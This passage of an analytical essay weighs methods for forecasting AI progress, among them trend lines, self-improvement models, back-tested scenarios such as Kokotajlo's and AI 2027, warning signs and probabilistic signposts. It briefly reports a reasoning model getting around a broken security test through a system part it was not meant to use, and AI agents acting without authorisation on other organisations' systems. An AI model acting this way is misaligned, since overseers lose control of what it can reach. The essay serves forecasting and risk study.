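| 1.5 | 2 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 |

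The first row follows the sequence Christiano used in the debate. It is generous because it assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. It would also imply infinitely many doublings within two years, so *h* would have to rise or *s* fall at some point. The last row could describe AI that writes excellent code but spends most of its time waiting for chips to run experiments on.

Nobody has good measurements of *h* and *s* for AI research as a whole. In a 2013 MIRI technical report, Yudkowsky posed a set of questions about such "returns on cognitive reinvestment" that are still open.

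In this model, crossing the threshold doesn't look dramatic. If *h*/*s* is 0.95, the doublings take 12, 11.4 and 10.8 months, a change too small to distinguish from the noise in METR's horizons. Christiano answers the nuclear pile analogy in essentially this way. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, so its first doublings should take about a year, and he sees no reason why they should take seconds. Yudkowsky expects AI to go from mediocre to excellent self-improvement in a month, or possibly an hour. The reaction in a pile can grow very quickly because each generation is so short. The equivalent in AI is the time it takes to train and test a better system. This is currently months, but it would be shorter if an AI could improve itself without a new training run.

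The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is helping but doesn't show that *s* exceeds *h*. An accelerating loop could explain the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic, but so could more chips, more staff or a better training method. Even if OpenAI's agents had instantly done 35% of all research, rather than 35% of the tasks that take people four to eight hours, the remaining 65% would have limited the speed-up to about 1.5 times. (This ignores the help people get from AI with their remaining tasks, so the true limit could be higher.) Naam's doubts about the well-known charts apply here too, because the choice of a research question is much harder to grade than a coding task. Epoch's industry-wide index shows no second bend so far.

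Existing trend lines include AI's past help with research, but not the extra help that better systems will give, unless the forecaster fits a curve that can accelerate. Early signs of this extra help should appear in how much work people in laboratories hand over to AI before they appear in any capability score. Sarma and colleagues think the laboratories are best placed to track this, though competition gives each a reason to keep its figures private.

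### A new way of training

Trends can also bend when somebody finds a better method. Reasoning models are the recent case, and Ho and colleagues' scores give a rough estimate of how far they broke the trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September, and the smaller one, o1-mini, scored 2.16. At the pace before April 2024, that 0.35-unit gain would have taken a year. It took less than three months, so o1-mini was about nine months ahead of the old trend.

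Progress stayed faster after that. The score rose by about 0.54 units a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, released in August 2025, compared with 0.35 before. Two models are too few to establish a slope, but Grace noticed the same pattern of a modest break followed by a faster trend in older technologies. The training method seems to have mattered more than model size, at least at first. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 without this kind of training, scored 2.09, less than o1-mini.

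Yudkowsky could fairly point out that a forecaster who extended the curve for ordinary language models would have missed this. Christiano could reply that nine months is a small break, and that weak versions came before strong ones. He gave much the same answer in 2021, when Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had made the earlier performance graphs jump. Christiano thought it had helped significantly, but not hugely compared with making models bigger.

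A new method can raise the growth rate for a while because it starts small. If a company spends 1% of its computing power on a new kind of training, it can increase that a hundredfold without buying more chips, but only once. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown for this reason.

A long trend line includes the effects of past inventions, so extending it means assuming that new ones will arrive at about the same rate. Extending a line fitted only to data since late 2024 means assuming something stronger, that the gains from reasoning will continue or that something equally good will replace them. New methods usually appear in papers and prototypes before they affect the best scores, but a laboratory that recognises a valuable one may stop publishing about it, cutting off this early evidence when it would be most useful.

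### Running short of power, chips, data or money

AI developers have kept progress going partly by spending more, and spending cannot grow quickly forever. If the best model cost $1 billion to train and that cost tripled every year, training the best model seven years later would cost about $2.2 trillion. No company could pay that unless AI had already become a large part of the economy.

The more that progress has come from rising spending, the more it will slow when spending levels off. Suppose a measure of progress doubles three times a year, twice because of more computing power and once because of better methods. If computing power stops growing, the doubling time lengthens from four months to twelve. It may lengthen further, because researchers also need computing power to test new methods.

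Forecasters can see some of these limits coming. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so forecasters can use construction plans and orders to estimate the maximum capacity a few years ahead. Sarma and colleagues count trends in computing power and capital investment among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value. Limits on data are less clear, because people write new text slowly but developers can replace some of it with model-generated text or with practice on problems that a computer can check. Funding can change with the least warning, since investors can change their minds within weeks.

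Chip supply can also fail suddenly. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a possible bet on Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them in Taiwan, and agreed that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could spoil it. Christiano also expected competitors to erode Nvidia's high prices, but its profit margins rose in the AI boom that followed. The money in that part of the industry did not quickly attract many competitors, which is a small point in Yudkowsky's favour. With so few suppliers, one failure could affect nearly everyone.

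A trend line fitted to years of fast-growing investment reflects that growth. It does not show limits that developers have not reached yet, just as the early part of a logistic curve does not show where the curve will level off.

### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also slow AI progress on purpose, and some of them paused part of their training in August and September 2026. Short pauses are hard to see in the data. If a time horizon doubles every 100 days, a two-week pause in all training leaves it about 9% lower than it would have been, while METR's estimate for a single model is often uncertain by a factor of two. A three-month pause would leave it 46% lower. In either case, the trend line shifts to the right and then continues at its old slope, unless the pause continues or developers keep repeating it.

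If companies stop releasing models but keep training them, Epoch's index will flatten and then jump when releases resume. A forecaster could easily mistake the flat stretch for a technical limit and the jump for a breakthrough. The past trend contains no long, industry-wide pause, so extending it assumes that none will happen. The early signs of a pause would be political or organisational, such as an accident or a dispute inside a company, and would not appear in a capability score.

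Christiano himself thought that one kind of pause would make a sudden takeoff very likely. If people can't or won't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and later start using it, they will get the accumulated gains all at once. Suppose AI could take over 50% of research one year and 90% the next. Without a ban, research would become twice as fast and then ten times as fast. If a ban covered both years and then ended, the whole tenfold increase would arrive at once, and forecasters would face a sudden jump instead of an acceleration they could have followed.

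## Which method gave better warning of the AI developments of 2020 to 2026?

AI changed enough between 2020 and 2026 for a small back-test. This one covers six developments:

- In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks nobody had specifically trained it for, largely because it was so big.
- By January 2023, two months after its release, ChatGPT had about 100 million users.
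- In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models.
- By May 2026, according to Anthropic, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its own software.
- In July 2026 developers disclosed that AI agents had acted without authorisation on other organisations' systems.
- In August and September 2026 some developers paused part of their training.

Only sources published before the event get credit. "Yes" means the source described the event specifically enough for a stranger to check whether it had happened. "Partly" means it described a related ability, a smaller version of the event, or a condition under which the event would occur. The lead time runs from publication to the dates above. The last row lists failures, which count against a method.

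| Development | Scenarios | Early signs | Trend lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities from scaling | No | Partly, 15 months | Partly, 4 months |
| Mass use of chat assistants | Yes, 17 months | Partly, 17 months | No |
| Reasoning models | Yes, 37 months | Partly, 30 months | No |
| AI writes most code at a laboratory | Partly, 13 months | Partly, 19 months | Partly, 14 months |
| Agents act without authorisation | Partly, 15 months | Partly, 22 months | No |
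| Voluntary pauses in training | Partly, 16 months | Partly, 32 months | No |
| Failures | AI propaganda splits the internet; chip shortage eases | Canaries gave no usable alarm | Chatbot market and algorithmic progress far too low |

The scenario column covers only two scenarios, and Daniel Kokotajlo led the writing of both. Most other detailed sets of scenarios, including the government ones, look ahead to 2030, so they can't be scored yet. The early signs and trend lines come from well-known publications, and a wider search might find better ones.

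### Behind the grades

Neither scenario existed when GPT-3 came out. OpenAI's report on its predecessor, GPT-2, had shown in February 2019 that a language model could do some translation and question answering without being trained for those tasks, and that bigger versions did better. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found that a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as model size, data and computing power increase. Extending that curve gave a good forecast of GPT-3's error, but not of its ability to do arithmetic.

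Kokotajlo (2021) used all three methods to anticipate chatbots in one blog post, *What 2026 looks like*. His scenario had people paying for entertaining but erratic chatbots in 2022, and enthusiasm becoming "insane" in 2023. A day after publishing, he added a weak signal, that chatbots in China already had 10 million active users. He also added a trend line for the global chatbot market, which was worth about $2 billion a year and growing by around 30% annually. At that rate the market would have reached $5.7 billion in 2025, when OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of about $20 billion (not all of it from chat). Kokotajlo had correctly expected faster growth than the trend line implied.

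Google reported in October 2024 that AI was generating over a quarter of its new code, which engineers then checked. METR's first paper on time horizons, in March 2025, implied that AI would soon handle much longer programming tasks. Neither gave a date by which AI would write most code, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the same month that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, counts his forecast as a miss. That is fair, since even Anthropic took about 14 months to pass 80%, but anyone who had prepared for his forecast would have been early but right about the direction.

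The best early sign in the table concerns unauthorised action. OpenAI's safety report on its first reasoning model, in September 2024, described how the model got around a broken security test by using a part of the test system that it wasn't supposed to need. The report called the incident harmless but connected it to an old worry that an AI system pursuing a goal may gather resources nobody meant it to have, so OpenAI recognised the sign when it published it. Trend lines measured whether agents were capable of exceeding their permissions, but none measured whether they would do so.

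The pauses also had a written precedent in OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023, which committed the company not to develop a model further if its risk remained at the highest level. The framework gets only "partly" because it is uncertain whether a company will keep such a promise. The 2025 scenario gets the same grade because the leading company slows down in one of its two endings but races on in the other. One of the two had to happen, so describing both is not a forecast of either.

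### What Kokotajlo expected in 2021

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, and then wrote 2023 the same way, continuing until he reached 2026. He did this to avoid choosing an ending first and arranging events to reach it. He expected reality to diverge quickly from his story, and invited anyone who later criticized him for this to produce an equally detailed story they had written in 2021.

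Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the results with him.

| Forecast | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training a top model costs over $100 million, and revenue covers it | 2023 | Right |
| The United States and China fight over chips | 2024 | Began in 2022 |
| Nobody trains substantially bigger models | 2024 | Some developers did |
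| The chip shortage eases | 2024 | It got worse |
| AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | 2025 | 2022, with an asterisk |
| Models improve by running longer before they answer | 2025 | September 2024 |
| Safety researchers set traps for AI systems and get confusing results | 2025 | Right |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work | 2026 | Right |
| AI propaganda divides the internet into rival territories | 2024 to 2026 | No visible effect on that scale |

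(The asterisk is that the Diplomacy program's human opponents didn't know they were playing against a machine.)

This is a remarkable record for a story covering five years, though the developments he misdated all came earlier than he expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that Kokotajlo got everything right and then lists exceptions, but its writer co-wrote the second scenario and so was not an independent judge. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been lucky with the exact years.

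Much of the story is about propaganda and censorship, and a government that acted on those predictions in 2021 would have spent much of its effort on a problem that has not appeared in the form Kokotajlo described. He mostly concedes this, though he adds that the effect could be large and hidden. Until someone can measure that effect, the prediction has to count as a miss in a back-test.

Kokotajlo also got some of the causes wrong. He thought developers would train language models on games such as Diplomacy, and that useful assistants would follow about a year later. The Diplomacy program arrived three years earlier than he predicted, and the assistants came about four years after it. Developers trained the assistants on mathematics, coding and web research instead of games. Someone who took the Diplomacy program as a sign that assistants were about a year away would have expected them in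 2023.

Collier suggests that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long it takes to build physical things such as chip factories. Kokotajlo accepts the point about factories but not the generalisation. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots regularly by 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions. He had also written that growth in the number of chatbot users would slow in 2024, so even his best forecast underestimated how many people would use them.

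### AI 2027 at 65% speed

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues used the same method with a bigger team to write *AI 2027* (2025). They wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on trend lines, war games and comments from experts. In the story, AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. They later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

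In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained the main trade-off. A vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people something specific to think through and grade.

The authors did the grading themselves. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast each measure moved with how fast it moved in the story, so that a score of 1 means exactly on pace. In the story, for example, a company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which Lifland later gave as 44% of the predicted speed. Other results were:

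| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the story's pace in 2025, and in July 2026 the authors put it closer to 75%. The story places the transition from automated coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the transition would run from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029 (32 to 51 months after publication), and at 75%, from August 2027 to December 2028 (28 to 44 months). The authors also expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future. Adjusting for this moved the 65% projection to between mid-2028 and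 mid-2030.

The 65% figure depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The result for METR's 80% time horizon depends even more on which forecast is used for comparison. Horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, because that curve contained an error. Comparing against the typical path tests the model better, but readers in 2025 saw the published curve.

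Most of the descriptive predictions also held up. AI assistants that book trips or order food struggled to find users in 2025, while coding agents did well. Some of these predictions were easy, and the authors acknowledge that their account of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. One reader pointed out that claims about whether an AI system really shares its developers' goals cannot be graded yet.

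Outside critics have focused on the weak results that the average hides. The blog Second Thoughts argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up AI research, which scored only 17% in the forecasters' own grading. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story, which moved the whole line down but left its slope about the same. They also pointed out that AI companies' revenue had overtaken the forecast. The reply is reasonable, but it means that in April 2025 they were wrong about the starting value of the measure that drives the rest of the story.

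Naam compares the forecast with real work. A typical path at the story's speed puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that take people two to four hours, so their 80% horizon on that work was under two hours, at least 60 times shorter. METR's tidier tasks would give a longer horizon, but the gap is large enough that the choice of tasks matters.

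The most important objection for judging *AI 2027* as a warning came from a reader of Second Thoughts, who pointed out that the scenario contains two stories, an ordinary one that runs until early 2027 and an abrupt one after that. Getting the first right does not show that the second is right, and all the predictions graded so far come from the first.

### The canaries that nobody heard

Cremer and Whittlestone published their canaries, or early warning signs, in time to cover most of these developments. The grades here are judgements, because researchers never agreed on tests for the canaries.

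| Canary | Met by late 2026? | What should have followed | Did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol-like representations | Probably, but nobody can say when | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts, flexible memory | Grammar and mathematics yes, memory in part |
| Flexible memory | In part, since models can keep and reread notes | Continual learning, analogies, coping with late rewards | Analogies and long tasks largely, continual learning no |
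| Positing unobservables | In part, since models can reason about people's intentions | Reasoning about causes | In part |

Several of the advances therefore arrived without a usable warning. A canary has to appear before the advances it warns of, but fluent grammar and passable analogies came years before anything like flexible memory. This is probably because a single way of training improved many abilities at once, a possibility that threatened the method from the start. Kokotajlo still counts learning on the job among the transitions to come.

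In hindsight, the list of milestones was more useful than the map. In 2020 Cremer and Whittlestone listed grammar, reading comprehension, answering questions about pictures, and mathematical reasoning among the abilities that AI still lacked. AI systems now do all four well. The list would have been a good guide to what might soon change, but not to the order or the dates.

Cremer and Whittlestone's later version has a second example, on manipulating voters. They supposed that clumsy bots held such campaigns back, because people stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a machine, so better language processing would be the warning sign. Language processing has since improved enormously, but Collier and Kokotajlo agree that AI has influenced politics less than many people feared. The example was only an illustration, and the harm may be hard to see, but on present evidence this canary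 would have given a false alarm.

### Who recognised the signs of reasoning models?

Researchers published the main ideas behind reasoning models more than two years before OpenAI released one. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write explanations and trained it on the ones that led to correct answers, which is broadly similar to how reasoning models were later trained. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI thought an internal project on mathematics might be a breakthrough.

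People noticed the first result at once, and writing out steps soon became a standard trick, but that didn't mean they saw it as a sign that progress would speed up. Kokotajlo came closest to seeing this. He described models writing "notes-to-self" before either paper appeared, and predicted that developers would turn from making models bigger to making them run longer. But he also wrote that in 2024 the notes would work much less well than hoped, and they began to work that year.

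Forecasters seem to have recognized the importance of training on reasoning mostly in hindsight. Those who extended the old trend in September 2024 came out too low, which suggests that they did not expect the new method to speed up progress. Researchers in 2022 were also proposing new model designs and ways to look up facts and save computing power. Someone scanning for weak signals who flagged 20 such ideas would have caught training on reasoning, along with many that mattered less. A fair test would take everything that forecasters published between March 2022 and August 2024 and count how many of them named training on reasoning as a likely cause of faster progress.

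### How experts and forecasters did

The record suggests that most informed people did not expect these developments, so the scenarios may have added useful warning. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt hired professional forecasters to predict AI scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters badly underestimated progress on the mathematics and general knowledge benchmarks, but slightly overestimated progress on one that tested whether image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering.

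In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of forecasting on geopolitical questions. It published the first scores in 2025. On four AI questions, the superforecasters had given what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts had given it 24.6%.

| Who forecast | What | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
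| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | Score on competition mathematics, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| The same | Score on general knowledge, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Chance of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | It happened |
| Experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% | It happened |
| Survey respondents, 2025 | Score on SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |

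The 2025 survey breaks the pattern because its respondents overestimated progress on the benchmark, though they still underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect higher scores, and advises forecasters as a group not to revise their views much because of the overshoot. Forecasters can be too optimistic about a benchmark and too pessimistic about the economy at the same time, so judging their forecasts simply as "too fast" or "too slow" can be misleading.

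In 2026, forecasters were again mostly underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was doing so substantially. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months happens in six to 18 months, which fits Amodei's forecast about code.

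Todd also scored his own March 2025 projection of where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026, and his numbers were too low. This is one of the clearer recorded failures of extrapolation, because he had correctly identified the forces that would keep progress going.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of when transformative AI might arrive, which relied on trends in computing, failed in a similar way. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become, but she assumed that better methods would improve efficiency by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow about 4-fold at the first rate and about 240-fold at the second. She had taken the 30% largely from a study of an old image-recognition task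 on which most of the easy gains were gone, so she was extending the wrong trend.

Many forecasts have also been too bold. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and another forecast gave a 60% chance that a particular family of models would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar problems that year. *2025 in AI predictions* grades the first as mostly false and the second as false. AI Forecast Ledger counts only one of its five settled forecasts as correct, but it collects the loudest predictions, which are unlikely to be typical. The State of AI Report (2026) graded its own ten forecasts from 2025 and found two right, five partly right and three wrong.

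Published warnings also took time to change people's minds. Sarma and colleagues report that the experts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between surveys only a year apart. Kokotajlo's team became more cautious during 2025 and then reversed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because of METR's new time horizons. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi complained that others who shortened their forecasts after METR's November report on Anthropic should have done so months earlier, on the evidence already available.

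### How far to trust six cases

Scenarios have two full hits in the table and trend lines have none. If the two methods were equally good and two hits fell at random among their 12 entries, both would land in the scenario column about 23% of the time. The evidence for scenarios is even weaker than this suggests, because both hits come from one document by Kokotajlo. The table most directly tests his judgement, and other people using his method might do much worse.

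His 2021 story is also famous because it came true. If 50 people had each written such a story, with a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them did, and people would be reading that story today. Scoring everything written for the same 2021 workshop would be a fairer test. *AI 2027* largely avoids this problem because it became well known before anyone could check it. Its record is therefore the better guide to what a good scenario can do, even though it is weaker. The scenario was on pace in many respects but about a third to a half too fast overall.

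Hindsight also affects how people match forecasts to events. iDNES.cz's *Bill Gates tvrdí, že šéfové technologických firem bagatelizují hrozbu umělé inteligence* (2026), a Czech news article, recalls that *AI 2027* depended on independent agents before discussing the incidents of mid-2026. But by April 2025 nearly everyone in the industry already expected agents, so only a more specific prediction, such as agents ignoring the limits of a test, should earn credit. Early signs are the most vulnerable to hindsight. Of the six in the table, the Chinese chatbot users and OpenAI's 2024 incident are the least vulnerable, because the people who published them also wrote down what they might point to.

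The choice of events also favours scenarios, because all six are new kinds of thing, which trend lines cannot describe. A list of six quantities would have favoured trend lines. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing power, and the time-horizon trend of February 2025 was still accurate to within a factor of two nine months later. For a planner in 2021, Kokotajlo's scenario would have been the best guide to what sort of AI to prepare for, but the trend lines for computing power would have been a better guide to how much electricity to order.

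## Do scenarios and weak signals work better together?

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of chatbots combined a scenario with a weak signal. Some planners want to do this routinely, using scenarios to decide which signals to look for and then checking those signals to find out which scenario is coming true.

### What each method misses

*Enhancing Horizon Scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios* (Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire, 2017) compares which futures people can identify with each method. Scanners start from events that have already happened, so they can find only futures that have already shown some sign. Scenario writers can also imagine causes that don't exist yet. But a workshop often ends once the team has written its scenarios and tested its plans against them, and nobody then checks whether any of those futures is starting to happen.

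Suppose a government takes control of its leading AI laboratories in 2029, after an accident that nobody has reason to expect today. People scanning for weak signals in 2026 can't find this, because there are no signs of it yet. A scenario team might imagine it, but the idea will be of little use in 2029 if nobody has watched for accidents or draft emergency laws in the meantime.

Many people recommend combining scenarios with weak signals, but few explain how. Rowe and colleagues searched 20 years of journals and found 22 studies that suggested or illustrated doing so. Only six gave any detail on how to identify weak signals. Several others advised planners to consult people with varied backgrounds, and four gave no advice or assumed that planners already knew the signals.

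One of the more detailed studies covered Nokia and the oil company Statoil. Planners there turned scenarios into categories, collected news, company reports and employees' opinions under each, and judged which scenarios had become more likely. Without scenarios, finding the right signals is largely luck. But Rowe and colleagues think scenario-based scanning of this kind is focused but naive, because it finds only signs of futures the team has already described.

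### Working backwards from an outcome

Their remedy is to change how the team builds its scenarios. In the usual stages, a team starts with driving forces and works forward to outcomes. In the "backwards logic method", it starts with an extreme outcome and works back to causes that scanners can watch for now. The imaginary testing agency could go through the six steps like this:

1. The team lists what the organisation wants to achieve. The agency wants to examine every powerful model before the model can do serious harm.
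2. It imagines an extremely good and an extremely bad result. At worst, a model that the agency has never heard of does great damage outside the company that built it.
3. It traces the causes back to the present. The model did damage because it had wide access to computer systems and no outsider had examined it. No outsider had examined it because the company never released it. The company kept it because computing power was scarce, and the model was worth more as a researcher than as a product.
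4. It looks for a different route to the same result. The agency might have the right to test unreleased models but lack the people to do it, because laboratories had hired its best testers.
5. It asks whether the result could be more extreme. Several companies might build on the same faulty agent software, so that the damage happens in many places at once. If the team can't think of anything worse, it writes down why.
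6. It takes the earliest cause in each chain as a "flag" for scanners.

The first chain gives the agency a flag it might not have chosen otherwise: a company moving computing power from its customers to its own research. Scanners could look for tighter usage limits on paid accounts, or longer gaps between the end of a model's training and its release. Most readers of AI news would overlook a change in usage limits unless somebody had already worked out what it could lead to.

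Rowe and colleagues describe an exercise held at a British university after the 2017 election left the government without a majority. One of the bad outcomes considered was a loss of more than 5% of turnover. In one chain of causes, Brexit talks stalled, the government fell, and a new Labour government abolished tuition fees but replaced them with too little public money. In the fifth step, participants realised that this could bankrupt many universities. Their flags, or warning signs, included a growing stalemate in the talks and a lost by-election.

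The stalemate came, and so did an election in December 2019, but the Conservatives won it and the fees stayed. The flag was right about the first part of the chain, but the rest never happened. Early flags will often turn out this way. If four more steps have to follow a flag, and each has a 70% chance once the one before it has happened, the outcome has only a 24% chance by that route. The university planned to respond by lobbying Labour for enough replacement funding, which costs little and so suited such weak evidence.

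A second example is less convincing. Rowe and colleagues argue that a British mortgage lender could have used the method at the end of 2007 to identify borrowers' trouble with monthly payments as a warning flag. It probably could have, but they were writing ten years after the crash and already knew which chain of events led to it.

### How far a signpost should move a belief

A company might also tighten its usage limits because it has too many customers. Before reacting to a flag, the agency should ask how likely the same observation would be in its other scenarios.

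Suppose the agency has three scenarios for AI progress and gives a plateau a 30% probability, a continued trend 50% and an acceleration 20%. Its signpost is independent confirmation, by the end of 2027, that AI systems reliably complete software projects that take a person several weeks. The agency puts the chance of this at 5% in a plateau, 40% if the trend continues and 80% in an acceleration. All these numbers are invented.

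If the confirmation arrives, the agency multiplies each scenario's probability by the chance of getting that confirmation in that scenario. It then divides each product by the sum of the products, 37.5%.

| Scenario | Probability before | Chance of the observation | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Continued trend | 50% | 40% | 20% | 53% |
| Acceleration | 20% | 80% | 16% | 43% |

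The observation nearly rules out a plateau, but it does little to distinguish the other two scenarios because it is only twice as likely in an acceleration as on the continued trend. The continued trend is still the most probable scenario. An official who had read only the acceleration scenario could easily miss this, since the event she was told to watch for has happened.

If 2027 ends without the confirmation, the probabilities become about 46%, 48% and 6%. The agency therefore needs a deadline for each signpost, or it will forget the ones that don't appear.

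To tell an acceleration from a continued trend, the agency needs a different signpost. Seeing an event with chances of 5%, 10% and 60% in the three scenarios would raise the probability of an acceleration from 20% to 65%. But the agency has only about an 18% chance of seeing such an event, so it may wait for years and learn little. It also has to avoid counting one development twice, since two reports about the same AI model are closer to one observation than to two.

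### The future nobody listed

This calculation treats the three scenarios as the only possibilities, but Shackle argued that no list of futures is complete. Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s for the same reason, according to Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde's *Borrowing from Keynes’ A Treatise on Probability* (2022).

The agency could follow Kaplan and Garrick, reserve 10% for "something else" and shrink the other three probabilities to fit. But it would then have to estimate how likely the signpost is in that unknown future, which nobody can do without knowing what the future is. Seeing the signpost would reduce "something else" to 0% if the signpost could not occur in that future, and raise it to 23% if the signpost were certain to occur. The probability of an acceleration could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 43%.

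The odds of an acceleration against a continued trend still double, whatever happens to the probability of "something else". So the agency can say which of its listed scenarios have become more likely relative to the others, even if it can't say how probable any of them is overall. It can also check the list for gaps. If an event happens that the team had described beforehand and thought very unlikely in every scenario, the team has probably left something out.

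Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde prefer to record "evidential weight", the economist John Maynard Keynes's idea of how much evidence a judgement rests on. They illustrate it with a woman who bets on two tennis matches. She has studied the players in the first match closely and thinks they are equally good, but she knows nothing about the players in the second. She gives each player a 50% chance in both matches, though her first judgement rests on much more evidence. They want to help planners choose which uncertain factors to build scenarios around. A scanning team could use the same record to decide where to search, since new information will usually change a judgement more when it rests on little evidence.

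### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a form of backward reasoning that does use probabilities. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews of about an hour with 21 experts, mostly on AI and its risks, and three superforecasters. They first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change their estimate. Interviewers usually asked them to trace one path of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with exact rules for deciding whether each event had happened.

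They ranked questions by "value of information", which depends on how much an answer would change a forecaster's estimate and how likely that answer is. A simple version is the average size of the change. The agency's first signpost has a 37.5% chance of raising the probability of an acceleration by 23 points and a 62.5% chance of lowering it by 14, so the average change is 17 points. Dramatic signposts often score poorly on this measure because they are unlikely. An event that would raise the probability by 70 points but has only a 1% chance produces an average change of 1.4 points.

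Eight superforecasters then rated 13 of the new questions and ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. A question's score was the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove on average. Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions about events by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). The difference was not statistically significant for later dates.

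The comparison favoured the new questions, which McCaslin and colleagues had designed to bear on extinction and filtered with quick forecasts. They had chosen the website questions mainly for popularity. Even the best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, would remove only 6.3% of the uncertainty. The question in third place was about a trend line, whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years until 2030.

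The scores also measure what forecasters *think* would change their minds. Nobody can check until 2030 whether they do change their minds as predicted, or whether they should. Several forecasters at first gave answers implying that extinction together with some earlier event was more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible. The two groups also wanted different signposts. Finding out whether anyone had built a human-level AI that shares human aims by 2070 would remove about 15% of the uncertainty for the experts, most of whom were worried about AI, but 0.4% for the more sceptical superforecasters. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that an event that alarms one group may not change the other group's views.

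It may not even be clear whether a signpost means the risk is higher or lower. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had first deprived many people of money, votes or freedom of movement. In a comment under the institute's online summary, Will Aldred asked why such a shock wouldn't lower the risk by frightening people into taking precautions. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each of these questions, and that in another of its studies, a similar group expected warnings involving mass deaths or large-scale damage to *lower* the risk. An agency that assigns a likelihood to a warning therefore has to account for how people will react to it.

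### Triggers that start a review

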